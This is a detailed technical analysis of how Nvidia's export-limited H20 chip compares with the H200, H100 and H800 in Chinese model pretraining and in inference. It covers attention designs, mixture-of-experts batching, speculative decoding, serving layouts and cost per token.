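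A chip that slows down without failing also holds up all the others, which have to wait for its results. *From Detection to Recovery* notes that one slow server stalls an entire job, and the operators it describes kept three of their 63 servers as spares.

Developers can reduce this dependence. Ant Group uses a method called EDiT, in which groups of chips train separate copies of the model and synchronise them only occasionally. A slow group can contribute fewer steps without holding up the rest. Ant Group reports speedups of up to 66%. The method makes a very large H20 cluster more practical, but the copies drift apart between synchronisations, unlike in standard training.

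The gap in computing speed makes little difference for small runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 25,100 H200-hours for a phase of continued pretraining on 974 billion tokens. A thousand H200s would finish that phase in about a day, and a thousand H20s would finish it in about a week even if they were slower by the full factor of 6.7.

### Ant Group's Ling models

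The clearest evidence of pretraining on H20s comes from Ant Group. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the company's Ling team trained Ling-Plus, an MoE model with 290 billion weights, of which each token uses 28.8 billion. The team pretrained it on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of hardware, which the paper labels A to E. The devices' specifications suggest that they include the A800, which was the export version of the A100. Device A appears to be Huawei's Ascend 910B, based on the figures for that chip in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

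| Device | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | FP8 | RMB per hour | RMB per hour for 1,000 trillion FLOP/s | Probable chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | no | 7 | 18.9 | Ascend 910B |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | no | 4.5 | 37.5 | unclear |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | no | 10 | 32.1 | A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | yes | 27.5 | 27.8 | H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | yes | 5.64 | 38.4 | H20 |

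Device E is almost certainly the H20. It has the same memory and FP8 support, and its speed differs from the H20's 148 trillion operations per second only by rounding. It was also the least available of the five devices in early 2025.

Ant Group estimates that pretraining on a trillion tokens costs 6.35 million RMB on device D and 5.08 million on a "lower-specification hardware system", a saving of 20%. The Ling team doesn't identify the cheaper system, so the saving doesn't show that H20s pretrain more cheaply than H100s. Arithmetic also costs more on device E than on any other device on the list.

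By the rule of six, training on a trillion tokens takes 1.7 × 10²³ operations, so Ant Group's prices imply that device D ran at an MFU of about 21%. If the cheaper system was device E, its MFU was 36%, and 3.9 H20s replaced one H100 or H800. If it was device A, its MFU was 18%. Both are plausible. Device E would fit ByteDance's finding that MFU is higher on slower chips, while device A could be cheaper without a higher MFU because it costs so little for its computing speed.

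Ling-Plus performed about as well as open models of similar size, so chips of this class can produce a competitive model. Its pretraining took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixty-fourth of the example run. At an MFU of 36%, 5,000 H20s would need about ten weeks. The Ling team also reports that it had difficulty moving a run between devices, because small differences in rounding built up into visibly different results.

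Ant Group says less about the hardware for its later, larger model, Ling-1T. *Every Activation Boosted* describes tests of the model on 2,016 "Hopper" GPUs, a name that covers the H20, H800 and H200. Engineers raised the MFU in those tests from 16.9% to 31.4%. Ling-1T uses about 50 billion weights per token and was trained on about 20 trillion tokens, which required about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If Ant Group measured MFU against the FP8 peak, training at 31.4% would have taken about a year on 2,016 H20s and about eight weeks on the same number of H800s. So if those 2,016 chips did the whole run, they were probably H800s or something equally fast.

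### What Chinese developers pretrained on

Before 2025, Chinese developers relied mainly on Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to Tom's Hardware. China also had enough H20s for a very large training run. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia GPUs in 2024, mostly H20s and H800s, but these were divided among many companies, which used a large part of them to serve models.

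ByteDance may have used H20s for a large run. *MegaScale-MoE* describes a production run that lasted months on more than 10,000 GPUs of an unnamed type. The model used 20 billion weights per token and was trained on "multi-trillion" tokens. In two months, 10,000 H800s at an MFU of 28% would have processed about 120 trillion tokens, which seems too many for that description. The same number of H20s at 40% would have processed about 26 trillion. The description therefore fits H20s better, but the GPUs could also have been older chips such as the A100, or the run could have had long interruptions.

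By 2026 more developers were pretraining on Chinese chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on them. Meituan built the 1.6-trillion-weight LongCat-2.0 without Nvidia hardware, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*. ByteDance has finished pretraining its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026).

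The H20's low arithmetic speed helps explain why China Telecom pretrained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C at 752 trillion BF16 operations per second, five times the H20's speed and 76% of the H200's. On paper, matching China Telecom's cluster would take about 41,600 H20s or 6,200 H200s. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and its large clusters have had poor MFU, so the 910C's real advantage over the H20 is smaller. Computing power is still scarce. In *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, Chi and Xu (2026) report that MiniMax's founder called the shortage the biggest constraint on the company's M4 model.

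Sources disagree about which chips trained DeepSeek-V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. Tom's Hardware says that DeepSeek trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei claims only that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* says that DeepSeek did not disclose whether it also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) says the split between the two is unknown. According to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report says that the company used both Nvidia and Huawei hardware to verify its method of distributing experts across chips. That test covers one component and doesn't show which chips did the pretraining.

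US officials have alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. The first technical evidence came in November 2026 from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Developers fill a model with random numbers before training it, and the exact values depend partly on the chip that generates them. Traces of these numbers survive in the finished weights. The traces in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group released from April 2026 onward match Blackwell, while those in the same companies' earlier models match Hopper.

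The match shows which kind of chip created the initial weights. A developer could in principle create them on one kind of chip and train on another, so Unemployment Labs says the evidence supports training on Blackwell but doesn't prove it. The V4-Flash evidence is also compatible with Huawei's statement, since DeepSeek could have used both kinds of chip.

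## Producing tokens, where the H20 can nearly keep up

In decode, an H20 often does more than 80% as much work as an H200, because both chips spend most of their time waiting for memory. The gap depends on the number of simultaneous users and the model's attention design. In the attention step, matching one H200 takes about 1.2 H20s with the design in Meta's Llama models, but can take 6.7 with the design in DeepSeek's models, as many as pretraining requires on paper.

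### One decode step

A language model is a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3 70B. To produce a token, the chip works through the layers in order. In each layer it first does attention, which compares the latest token with the earlier ones. It then does a feed-forward step, which processes the latest token on its own. Both steps need weights, and attention also needs the KV cache. After the last layer, the chip picks the next token and starts again.

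For a single user, reading the weights takes up almost the whole step. Even in a 4,000-token conversation, reading the cache adds only 0.3 ms to the H20's 17.5 ms.

*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) confirms this on the H200. With a single user, operations on the weight matrices take up 65–72% of a decode step, and memory limits their speed at any clock speed. Lowering the clock slows a chip's arithmetic but not its memory, which is a mild version of what Nvidia did to the H20.

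### What batching changes

Users in a batch share each reading of the weights, but each user has a separate KV cache because their conversations differ. Adding a user or lengthening a conversation increases the reading and the arithmetic in proportion, so the arithmetic intensity of attention stays the same.

The table shows the effect for Llama 3 70B on eight-chip servers, with weights in FP8 and the cache in BF16. The weight and attention times add up because the two steps alternate in every layer. The table excludes the time for exchanging data between chips.

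| Users | Tokens per conversation | Intensity of weight part | Intensity of attention | Eight H20s | Eight H200s | H20s per H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 2 | 8 | 2.2 ms | 1.9 ms | 1.2 |
| 64 | 4,000 | 128 | 8 | 6.4 ms | 4.0 ms | 1.6 |
| 256 | 4,000 | 512 | 8 | 25.6 ms | 11.0 ms | 2.3 |
| 64 | 32,000 | 128 | 8 | 24.8 ms | 19.3 ms | 1.3 |

The H20 falls further behind the H200 when each chip serves more users at once, because multiplying by the model's weights becomes compute-bound. The gap narrows as conversations get longer, because reading the KV cache then takes up most of each step.

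*Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) finds the same pattern in newer models. In GLM-5.2, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemma 4, batching raises arithmetic intensity only for the feed-forward weights, and every stage of decode stays well below the GPU's ridge point. But because the H20 has a low ridge point, it can be compute-bound in a stage where other GPUs are bandwidth-bound.

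### Mixture-of-experts models

An MoE model needs much larger batches before arithmetic becomes the limit, because each token uses only a few experts. Liu, in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, estimates how many experts a batch touches. If each token picks k of E experts at random, the share of experts that at least one of B tokens picks is:

share touched = 1 − (1 − k/E)^B

DeepSeek's large models use 8 of 256 routed experts, or 3%, for each token. A batch of 8 tokens uses 22% of the experts, and a batch of 64 uses 87%. With 64 users, the chips must therefore read most of the expert weights, but each expert they read processes only 2.3 tokens on average. In FP8, this gives an intensity of about 5 operations per byte, compared with 128 for a model that uses all its weights for every token.

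The average expert receives one thirty-second of the batch. An H20 needs 37 tokens per expert to reach full arithmetic speed, or about 1,200 tokens per step, while an H200 needs 206 per expert, or about 6,600 per step. Below about 1,200 tokens per step, memory bandwidth limits how fast the H20 can run the experts, and 1.2 H20s match one H200. Real batches are spread less evenly across experts, so popular experts reach the threshold at smaller batch sizes.

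A batch that large has to come from many chips, and the network must carry the tokens to their experts in time. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI developer StepFun, calculates the smallest share of its experts that a model can use for each token before the network can no longer keep the expert chips busy at 20 tokens per second for each user. The minimum is 0.7% on H20s and 5.8% on H800s, and the same formula gives 4.1% for H200s. DeepSeek-V3 uses 3.5%, including a shared expert that every token uses, so its experts could keep an H20 fully busy but not an H200.

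### Grouped-query attention

Attention splits its work among parallel units called heads. For every earlier token, the cache holds a key, which describes what the token is about, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Each head compares the new token's query with all the keys, then adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query.

In the original design, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one stored set. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads and 8 stored sets, so eight query heads share each one.

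The intensity follows from counting the work for one earlier token. Suppose each key and each value consists of d numbers:

- Comparing a query with the key takes d multiplications and d additions, or 2d operations.
- Adding the value to the result takes another 2d operations.
- The key and value take up 2d numbers, or 4d bytes in BF16.

If g query heads share the stored pair, the chip does 4d × g operations for 4d bytes, or g operations per byte. This ratio is 8 for Llama 3 70B and 1 for the original design. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) derives the same result for long texts. The H20's BF16 ridge point is 37, so attention is still bandwidth-bound with GQA, and the H200 runs it 1.2 times as fast as the H20.

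### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the cache much further. For each token and layer, it stores one compressed set of 576 numbers, 512 for the content and 64 for the token's position. All 128 query heads share this set, and the 512 content numbers serve as both key and value.

The count for one earlier token is now:

- Each head compares its query with all 576 numbers, which takes 1,152 operations.
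- Each head adds the 512 content numbers to its result, which takes 1,024 operations.
- The 128 heads together do 128 × 2,176 = 278,528 operations.
- The chip reads 576 numbers, or 1,152 bytes in BF16.

Dividing the operations by the bytes gives 242 operations per byte. Zadouri and colleagues approximate this as twice the number of heads, or 256. The factor of two comes from reading the content once and using it twice.

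MLA's arithmetic intensity of 242 is above the BF16 ridge points of both the H20 (37) and the H200 (206). Arithmetic speed therefore limits both chips, and one H200 does this step as fast as 6.7 H20s. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) argues from the same calculation that attention no longer needs special hardware, because MLA suits the balance of arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth in ordinary accelerators. MLA does suit the H200, whose ridge point is close to MLA's intensity, but the H20 has far too little arithmetic speed for it.

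In return, MLA saves a lot of memory. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many weights as Llama 3 70B, but its cache takes about 70 KB per token, compared with 328 KB for Llama. MLA saves this memory by doing more arithmetic, though the H20 has plenty of memory relative to its computing power.

### StepFun's test of three attention designs

StepFun compared MLA with the GQA of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and with its own design for Step-3, in which 64 query heads share one stored head. It assumes an 8-bit cache, which doubles the intensities, and lists 32 for Qwen3, 128 for Step-3 and 512 for MLA. The derivation above would give 484 for MLA. StepFun's figure is higher because its operation count uses all 576 numbers in both steps.

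At rental prices of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20, which chip is cheaper for attention depends on the model. StepFun calculates that attention for a million tokens of Qwen3 output, with 8,000 tokens of context, costs $0.135 on H800s and $0.054 on H20s. For DeepSeek-V3, the H800 is cheaper, at $0.054 compared with $0.128 on H20s. The costs for Step-3 are closer, at $0.048 on H800s and $0.040 on H20s.

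These costs assume that both chips reach their theoretical speeds. StepFun also timed one attention layer of each model on four chips with 256 requests, computing the attention itself in BF16. The table's predictions cover only the attention itself, while the measured times also include the weight matrices directly before and after it.

| Model (design) | Intensity in BF16 | H20s per H200, predicted | H20s per H800, predicted | H20s per H800, measured at 8,000 tokens | H20s per H800, measured at 32,000 tokens |
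|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (GQA) | 16 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Step-3 | 64 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MLA) | 242 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

In the test, the H20 is far slower at MLA, though by less than theory predicts. An H200 should run MLA about 1.2 times as fast as an H800, because it has enough bandwidth to do so at full arithmetic speed. At 32,000 tokens, the H800 is 4.3 times as fast as the H20, so the H200 would be about 5.2 times as fast.

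The Qwen3 result contradicts the prediction that the H20 would beat the H800. The H20 took more than twice as long. At 8,000 tokens, the H800 took 382 microseconds, close to the minimum of about 320 that its bandwidth allows. The H20 took 812 microseconds, though its bandwidth allows a minimum of about 270.

The software is the most likely cause. StepFun used FlashAttention-3, a program tuned for the H100. Meng and Pan's GQA test had the same intensity of 16 but used a program from Tencent, and the 141 GB H20 beat the H800 by a third. At most a sixth of that H20's speed can come from its higher bandwidth. GQA therefore works well on the H20 if the operator chooses software suited to the chip.

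### Splitting the heads across chips

Padding probably slowed the H20 when Meng and Pan simulated an eight-way split. It is a known problem in software tuned for faster chips. Hopper chips multiply matrices with an instruction that works on at least 64 rows at a time. If a program fills the rows with query heads and has only 16, the chip still does the arithmetic for 64 and throws away three quarters of the results.

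*FlashMLA-ETAP* (Dege, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affects DeepSeek-R1 on one server of eight H20s. The model is too large for a single chip, so the server splits the 128 heads across the chips, 16 on each. As in that simulation, each chip still reads the whole cache and does only about 30 useful operations per byte, so the H20 should almost keep up with an H200. But padding raises the total to about 121 operations per byte, and arithmetic becomes the limit again.

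The wasted arithmetic doesn't slow an H200, because 121 operations per byte is still below its ridge point of 206. In theory, padding alone raises the number of H20s needed to match one H200 from 1.2 to 3.9.

Dege and colleagues remove the padding by swapping the roles of the two matrices. The thousands of earlier tokens now fill the rows, and the 16 heads go on the other side of the multiplication, where small numbers are allowed. A final transposition gives the same result as before. With 16 requests of 64,000 tokens each, the swap raised the H20's useful speed from 32 to 89 trillion operations per second, or from 22% to 60% of its peak. With texts of 512 tokens, the speed rose only from 9 to 13 trillion.

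Memory seems more likely than arithmetic to limit the new program on long texts, although Dege and colleagues suspect arithmetic. By their figures, the program performs 89 trillion operations per second at 30 operations per byte, so it reads about 2.9 TB/s, or 74% of the H20's bandwidth. Dege and colleagues also overstate the H20's handicap by comparing its 148 trillion operations per second with 1,979 trillion for the H100, a figure that assumes sparsity.

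Another remedy is to change the model. Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1-Base to run either in MLA's compact form or as GQA with eight stored heads. In the GQA form, each of eight chips stores one head, so the chips no longer duplicate the cache. On eight 141 GB H20s, this form produced 22–35% more tokens with the same number of simultaneous requests. The conversion barely changed the average score on eight benchmarks (77.79% against 77.84%), but the converted model predicts ordinary text noticeably worse.

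### Memory capacity and the number of users

Long conversations quickly fill the memory left after loading the weights. DeepSeek's *A Deep Dive Into The Flash MLA FP8 Decoding Kernel on Hopper* (2025) puts the cache for one 128,000-token request at 8.72 GiB (9.4 GB), even with MLA's compression. DeepSeek therefore switched to an 8-bit cache when it doubled the maximum text length for its V3.2 model. On an H20, a smaller cache makes room for more users but does not speed up MLA, because memory bandwidth isn't what limits MLA on that chip.

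Liu shows how strongly capacity depends on the way chips share a model. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 with 671 billion weights, running on two servers with 16 ordinary H20s in total, and requests of 8,192 tokens each. Liu considers two layouts:

- *Split matrices.* Each chip holds a sixteenth of every weight matrix and computes 8 of the 128 heads for every user. Every chip needs a full copy of every user's cache.
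- *Split experts.* Each chip holds 16 of the 256 experts in a layer and a full copy of the attention weights. It does the attention for its own share of the users, so only one chip stores each user's cache.

The times in the table are for one decode step with 64 requests.

| | Split matrices | Split experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 10.5 ms | 14.7 ms |
| Reading the cache | 9.2 ms | 0.6 ms |
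| Arithmetic | 3.0 ms | 3.0 ms |
| Network | 8.9 ms | 10.7 ms |
| Maximum simultaneous requests | about 70 | about 644 |

Liu calculated these limits and has not yet tested either layout under load, although the network times are based on measurements from an H20 cluster. The gap in capacity is still credible because one layout stores each user's cache once and the other stores it 16 times.

Splitting the experts is worse for a single user. Liu calculates that a token would then take at least 11.8 ms, compared with 4.9 ms when the chips split the matrices. This helps explain why companies with the same hardware have chosen different layouts.

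By Liu's formula, with the same allowance for overhead, 16 H200s would hold about 150 requests if they split the matrices and about 1,900 if they split the experts. That is two to three times the H20's capacity, although an H200 has only 47% more memory. The 141 GB version of the H20 would match the H200's capacity.

### Why Liu's account treats attention arithmetic as minor

Liu says that reading the cache dominates attention in decode, which seems to contradict MLA's intensity of 242. Liu replies that the intensity of one operation is a separate matter from the total time of a step. That is correct, but the conclusion depends on three features of the example.

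The intensity of attention depends on how the model is laid out across chips. When 16 chips split the matrices, each chip reads the whole cache but computes attention for only 8 heads. The intensity then falls to about 15 operations per byte, which makes attention bandwidth-bound.

Liu calculates the arithmetic time using the H20's FP8 speed. According to StepFun, DeepSeek's own implementation does attention in BF16, which takes twice as long.

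*The number of users.* With 64 requests, reading the weights takes so long that the arithmetic can hide behind it.

When the chips split the experts, however, each chip computes all 128 heads for its own users. Even at 64 requests, attention then needs about 2 ms of arithmetic for 0.6 ms of cache reading. Weight reading stays almost constant as users join, but arithmetic keeps growing. On Liu's figures, arithmetic starts to take longer than memory reading at about 390 requests, or about 210 with attention in BF16, both well below the layout's limit of 644.

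At 644 requests with attention in BF16, H20s would need about 50 ms per step for arithmetic. H200s would need 17 ms, mostly to read memory, so one H200 would do the work of 2.9 H20s. At 64 requests, it does the work of only 1.2. Attention arithmetic therefore matters little in the lightly loaded system that Liu describes, but it is the main limit on an H20 cluster at full load.

A slow network could shrink this advantage. Liu's figures imply that exchanging data would take about 44 ms per step at 644 requests, whether the servers use H20s or H200s. On such a network, H200s would finish only slightly sooner than H20s.

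### Sparse attention

DeepSeek-V3.2 now applies full attention only to the most relevant earlier tokens, which it selects using scores from a small added component, the indexer. Liu's example assumes that this cuts the work to a quarter at 8,192 tokens. When the chips split the matrices, reading the cache takes 2.3 ms instead of 9.2 ms, and the arithmetic for the whole step falls from 3.0 ms to 1.5 ms.

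The maximum stays at about 70 requests because the chips have to keep the entire cache, since the model may need any earlier token at a later step. Sparse attention doesn't change MLA's intensity either, since all 128 heads still use each selected token. It helps the H20 by reducing the amount of this arithmetic. In the example with 644 requests and split experts, the time the H20s spend on arithmetic falls from 50 to 20 ms, and the number of H20s per H200 falls from 2.9 to 1.5.

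These figures leave out the indexer, which still has to process every earlier token. Liu considers it minor at 8,192 tokens but says a calculation for long texts must include it.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a smaller model or an extra part of the main model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the predictions in one step. If the first three of four predictions are right, the system produces at least three tokens from one read of the main model's weights and cache.

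Checking s tokens at once multiplies the arithmetic by s while the chip reads about the same number of bytes, so the intensity also rises by a factor of s. For a single user of Llama 3 70B, checking four tokens at once adds almost no time on either chip, because four is far fewer than the 37 tokens at which an H20 reaches full arithmetic speed. With many users, the H20 runs out of spare arithmetic capacity first: if each user has two tokens to check, it becomes compute-bound on the weights at about 19 users, and the H200 at about 103.

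Meng and Pan measured the effect on attention alone. The table gives the number of tokens checked per second in one attention layer, including guesses the model would later reject.

| Design and chip | One token per step | Two tokens per step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, H800 | 74,700 | 148,000 | 2.0 times |
| GQA, 141 GB H20 | 100,600 | 145,200 | 1.4 times |
| MLA, H800 | 261,300 | 272,300 | 1.04 times |
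| MLA, 141 GB H20 | 47,400 | 54,000 | 1.14 times |

With GQA, the H20 loses its lead over the H800 when each step checks two tokens instead of one. An H200 with the same software should be about 1.4 times as fast as the H800, because bandwidth limits both chips in this work. One H200 would then match about 1.5 of these H20s with two tokens per step, up from 1.1 with one. With MLA, neither the H20 nor the H800 gains much, because checking one token already needs nearly all of the H800's arithmetic speed and far more than the H20 has. *AMLA* (2025) also notes that predicting several tokens at once increases MLA's already high demand for arithmetic.

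Splitting MLA's heads across chips leaves room for more speculative tokens. Hazy Research (2025), a group at Stanford University, tested DeepSeek's program on an H100 with 16 heads and four tokens per request, which fill the 64 rows exactly. With four requests of very uneven length, the H100 reached 144 trillion operations per second and 1.2 TB/s, far below both of its limits. The group's own program raised this to 183 trillion operations per second. An H20 could not exceed 148 trillion, but in such small, uneven batches it trails the H100 by much less than the chips' peak speeds suggest.

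Speculative decoding wastes arithmetic on wrong guesses, which matters more on a chip with no spare arithmetic capacity. StepFun expects the technique to raise Step-3's output by 50% or more on H800s, where attention leaves some of that capacity unused, but does not expect a significant gain on the H20.

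## Serving whole requests: prompts, response times and mixed fleets

To serve a request, a chip processes the prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer (decode). The number of H20s needed to match one H200 depends on the lengths of the prompt and answer, how much of the prompt the server has already cached, and how quickly the operator has promised to respond. In published deployments of DeepSeek's large models, one H100 did the work of about three H20s in both phases. An H200 also costs nearly three times as much as an H20, so the two chips are close in cost per token.

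### One request on eight chips of each type

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 use 37 billion of their 671 billion weights for each token. Prefill of an 8,000-token prompt takes two operations per active weight and token:

2 × 37 × 10⁹ × 8,000 ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁴ operations

In FP8, this prefill takes at least 250 ms on eight H20s and 37 ms on eight H200s, a ratio of 6.7. Reading all the weights once takes only 21 ms on the H20s and 17 ms on the H200s, so arithmetic speed limits both servers. These prefill times exclude attention between the prompt's tokens, which would add roughly a quarter to both.

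For decode, suppose each server answers 64 users at once. Each step reads about 620 GB of weights and cache, which takes 19.4 ms on the H20s and 16.2 ms on the H200s. Divided among 64 users, that is 0.30 ms of server time per answer token on the H20s and 0.25 ms on the H200s. The table adds the times for the two phases. These times are each request's share of the server's capacity, so a user waits longer than the table shows.

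| Request | Eight H20s | Eight H200s | H20s per H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 new tokens, 200-token answer | 311 ms | 88 ms | 3.5 |
| 8,000 new tokens, 4,000-token answer | 1,463 ms | 1,048 ms | 1.4 |
| 7,000 cached and 1,000 new tokens, 200-token answer | 92 ms | 55 ms | 1.7 |

The last row could represent a follow-up question about a document the server has already read. The H200 time is based on the server processing several such prompts together. With a single 1,000-token prompt, memory would limit the H200s, and the ratio would fall to about 1.4. All three rows are also based on the assumption that only memory limits decode, and this assumption becomes too favourable to the H20 as more users join.

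### DeepSeek models on H20s and H100s

The best measured comparison comes from two accounts by users and developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), SGLang's developers ran DeepSeek-V3 on H100s. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, which has the same size and structure, on Ant Group's 96 GB H20s.

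| Per eight-chip server, prompts of about 4,000 tokens | H20 | H100 | H100 ÷ H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill (tokens per second) | 16,500 | 50,302 | 3.0 |
| Servers sharing one model in prefill | 1 | 4 | |
| Decode (tokens per second) | 5,700 | 17,373 | 3.0 |
| Servers sharing one model in decode | 2 | 9 | |
| Users per chip in decode | 48 | 128 | |
| Time per token for each user | 67 ms | 59 ms | |

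The prefill ratio is less than half the theoretical 6.7 because the H20s came much closer to their peak speed than the H100s did. Counting only the arithmetic with the weights, the H20s reached 52% of their peak FP8 speed and the H100s 24%. The H100s lost some time because a few experts received more tokens than the rest. When tokens were spread evenly across the experts, the H100s processed 59,337 tokens per second, 3.6 times the H20 figure.

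The H100 was three times as fast as the H20 in decode, although memory bandwidth alone would put the H20 about a fifth ahead. One reason is the heavy arithmetic of DeepSeek's MLA. Another is that LMSYS spread the experts over 72 H100s, while Ant Group spread them over 16 H20s, so each H100 had fewer weights to read and more memory free for users' requests. The H100 result is also partly simulated, because LMSYS added dummy work to imitate speculative decoding and assumed that 70% of the guesses were right, while Ant Group used real speculative decoding.

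Ant Group's tests confirm that computing speed limits the H20 at large batch sizes. With one user per chip, checking four tokens per step instead of two raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 users per chip, the same change cut output from 675 to 554 tokens per second.

An H200 should match the H100 in prefill and be up to 1.43 times as fast in decode. In December 2025 the developers of vLLM, another open-source serving program, reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200 for a DeepSeek model on a multi-server cluster, up from about 1,500 in earlier benchmarks. The newer rate is 3.1 times Ant Group's best rate per H20, though the two tests used different software and clusters.

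### What a promised response time costs

An operator who promises faster answers has to serve fewer users per chip, so each reading of the weights produces fewer tokens. Ant Group sells three levels of service on its H20s:

| First token within | Each further token within | Users per H20 | Tokens per second per H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 70 ms | 48 | 714 |
| 1.5 s | 50 ms | 32 | 675 |
| 1 s | 30 ms | 12 | 423 |

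Smaller batches bring decode closer to the bandwidth-bound case, where the H20 does well. The limit on time to first token is harder for the H20 to meet, because its prefill is slow. At the rate Ant Group measured, a server takes half a second to prefill an 8,000-token prompt and six seconds for a 100,000-token one. Ant Group runs two prefill servers for each copy of the model to keep prompts from queuing.

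SemiAnalysis's *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* shows the same trade-off in tests from December 2025 to May 2026, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. Counting prompt and answer tokens together, an H200 handled 1,388 tokens per second when each user received 30 tokens per second, 982 at 50 and 249 at 100.

Ant Group's prefill rate and fastest service level together imply about 1,440 tokens per second per H20 for the same mix, slightly more than the H200's 1,388. An H20 can't outperform an H200 under the same conditions, so the set-ups must explain the near tie. Ant Group tuned its software for this model, used speculative decoding and measured each phase separately at full load.

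When serving a single user, a much newer chip is only moderately faster than the H20. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes Ant Group's current system for a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Eight 141 GB H20s produced up to 271 tokens per second for one user, while the best published rate for the B300, a Blackwell chip, was 383.7. The B300 was 1.42 times as fast, although it has 1.67 times the bandwidth and about 46 times the peak computing speed in the formats used.

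Ant Group uses ordinary H20s for prefill and the 141 GB version for decode, because only decode servers keep every active user's cache. It also stores the experts' weights in 4 bits, which frees memory for caches. With 16 users per chip, each H20 produced 584 tokens per second at 27 ms per token. A year earlier, ordinary H20s each produced 423 tokens per second at about the same response time with the smaller R1.

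### Cost per served token

LMSYS gives a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens in its H100 test with 2,000-token prompts, which implies about $2 per H100-hour. StepFun assumed $0.80 per H20-hour. At those prices, and the speeds measured with 4,000-token prompts, the costs per million tokens are:

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | $0.11 | $0.09 |
| Decode | $0.31 | $0.26 |

The H20 costs about 22% more per token than the H100 in both phases. It would break even at $0.66 an hour, a third of the H100's price. An H200 costs 2.6 to 3.0 times as much to buy as an H20, so if it does the work of three H20s, its cost per token is the same or slightly lower. The H20 would do better than these averages when serving mostly long answers to few users per chip.

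Response time affects cost more than the choice between the H20 and H200 does. SemiAnalysis estimates that running DeepSeek-R1 on the H200 costs $0.24 per million total tokens when each user receives 30 tokens per second, $0.34 at 50 and $1.36 at 100, assuming each chip costs $1.22 per hour.

Memory capacity also affects the cost of serving a model. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* puts the cost at $4.38 at 50 tokens per second, 13 times the cost on the H200. The model's 671 GB of weights don't fit in the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s, so at least two servers must share the model and exchange data for every token. For a model of this size, SGLang's *DeepSeek V3 1* recommends one server of H200s or two servers of H20s or H100s. Eight ordinary H20s can hold the weights, but this leaves only 97 GB for caches and everything else. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200* puts the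 cost of the same benchmark at $0.10 on the newer B200.

The cost per output token also depends on the length of the answer, because the server processes each prompt only once. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect on energy use for an H200 running a model with one billion weights, with 16 requests at a time and 4,000-token prompts. Lengthening the answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per output token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, while total energy rose fivefold. By these figures, processing the prompt and other fixed work used as much energy as generating about 116 output tokens.

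### Is the H20 20% faster than the H100?

Patel and colleagues claimed in 2023 that the H20 leads the H100 by over 20%. This is roughly right for decode with few users, because the H20 has 1.19 times the H100's memory bandwidth. For Llama 3 70B in FP8, the H20 stays ahead until each read of the weights serves about 44 users.

The H20 can also finish a whole request sooner than the H100, but the longer the prompt, the longer the answer must be for it to catch up. With one user and a 500-token prompt, the H20 starts its answer 0.2 seconds later but generates each token 3.4 ms faster, so it catches up after about 60 tokens. With an 8,000-token prompt, it catches up after about 900. Chatbot conversations in 2023 often had short prompts, which suited the H20.

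The H20's lead is larger than claimed when memory is tight. After loading the same model, a single H100 has room for seven 4,000-token conversations, while an H20 has room for 19. The H20 then produces about 2.7 times as many tokens per second as the H100. Spreading the model over several chips removes most of this advantage.

The claim is false for prefill, for large batches and for models with MLA, as the DeepSeek results show. It is false for every workload when the H20 is compared with the H200, because even the 141 GB H20 would at best match the H200 in decode.

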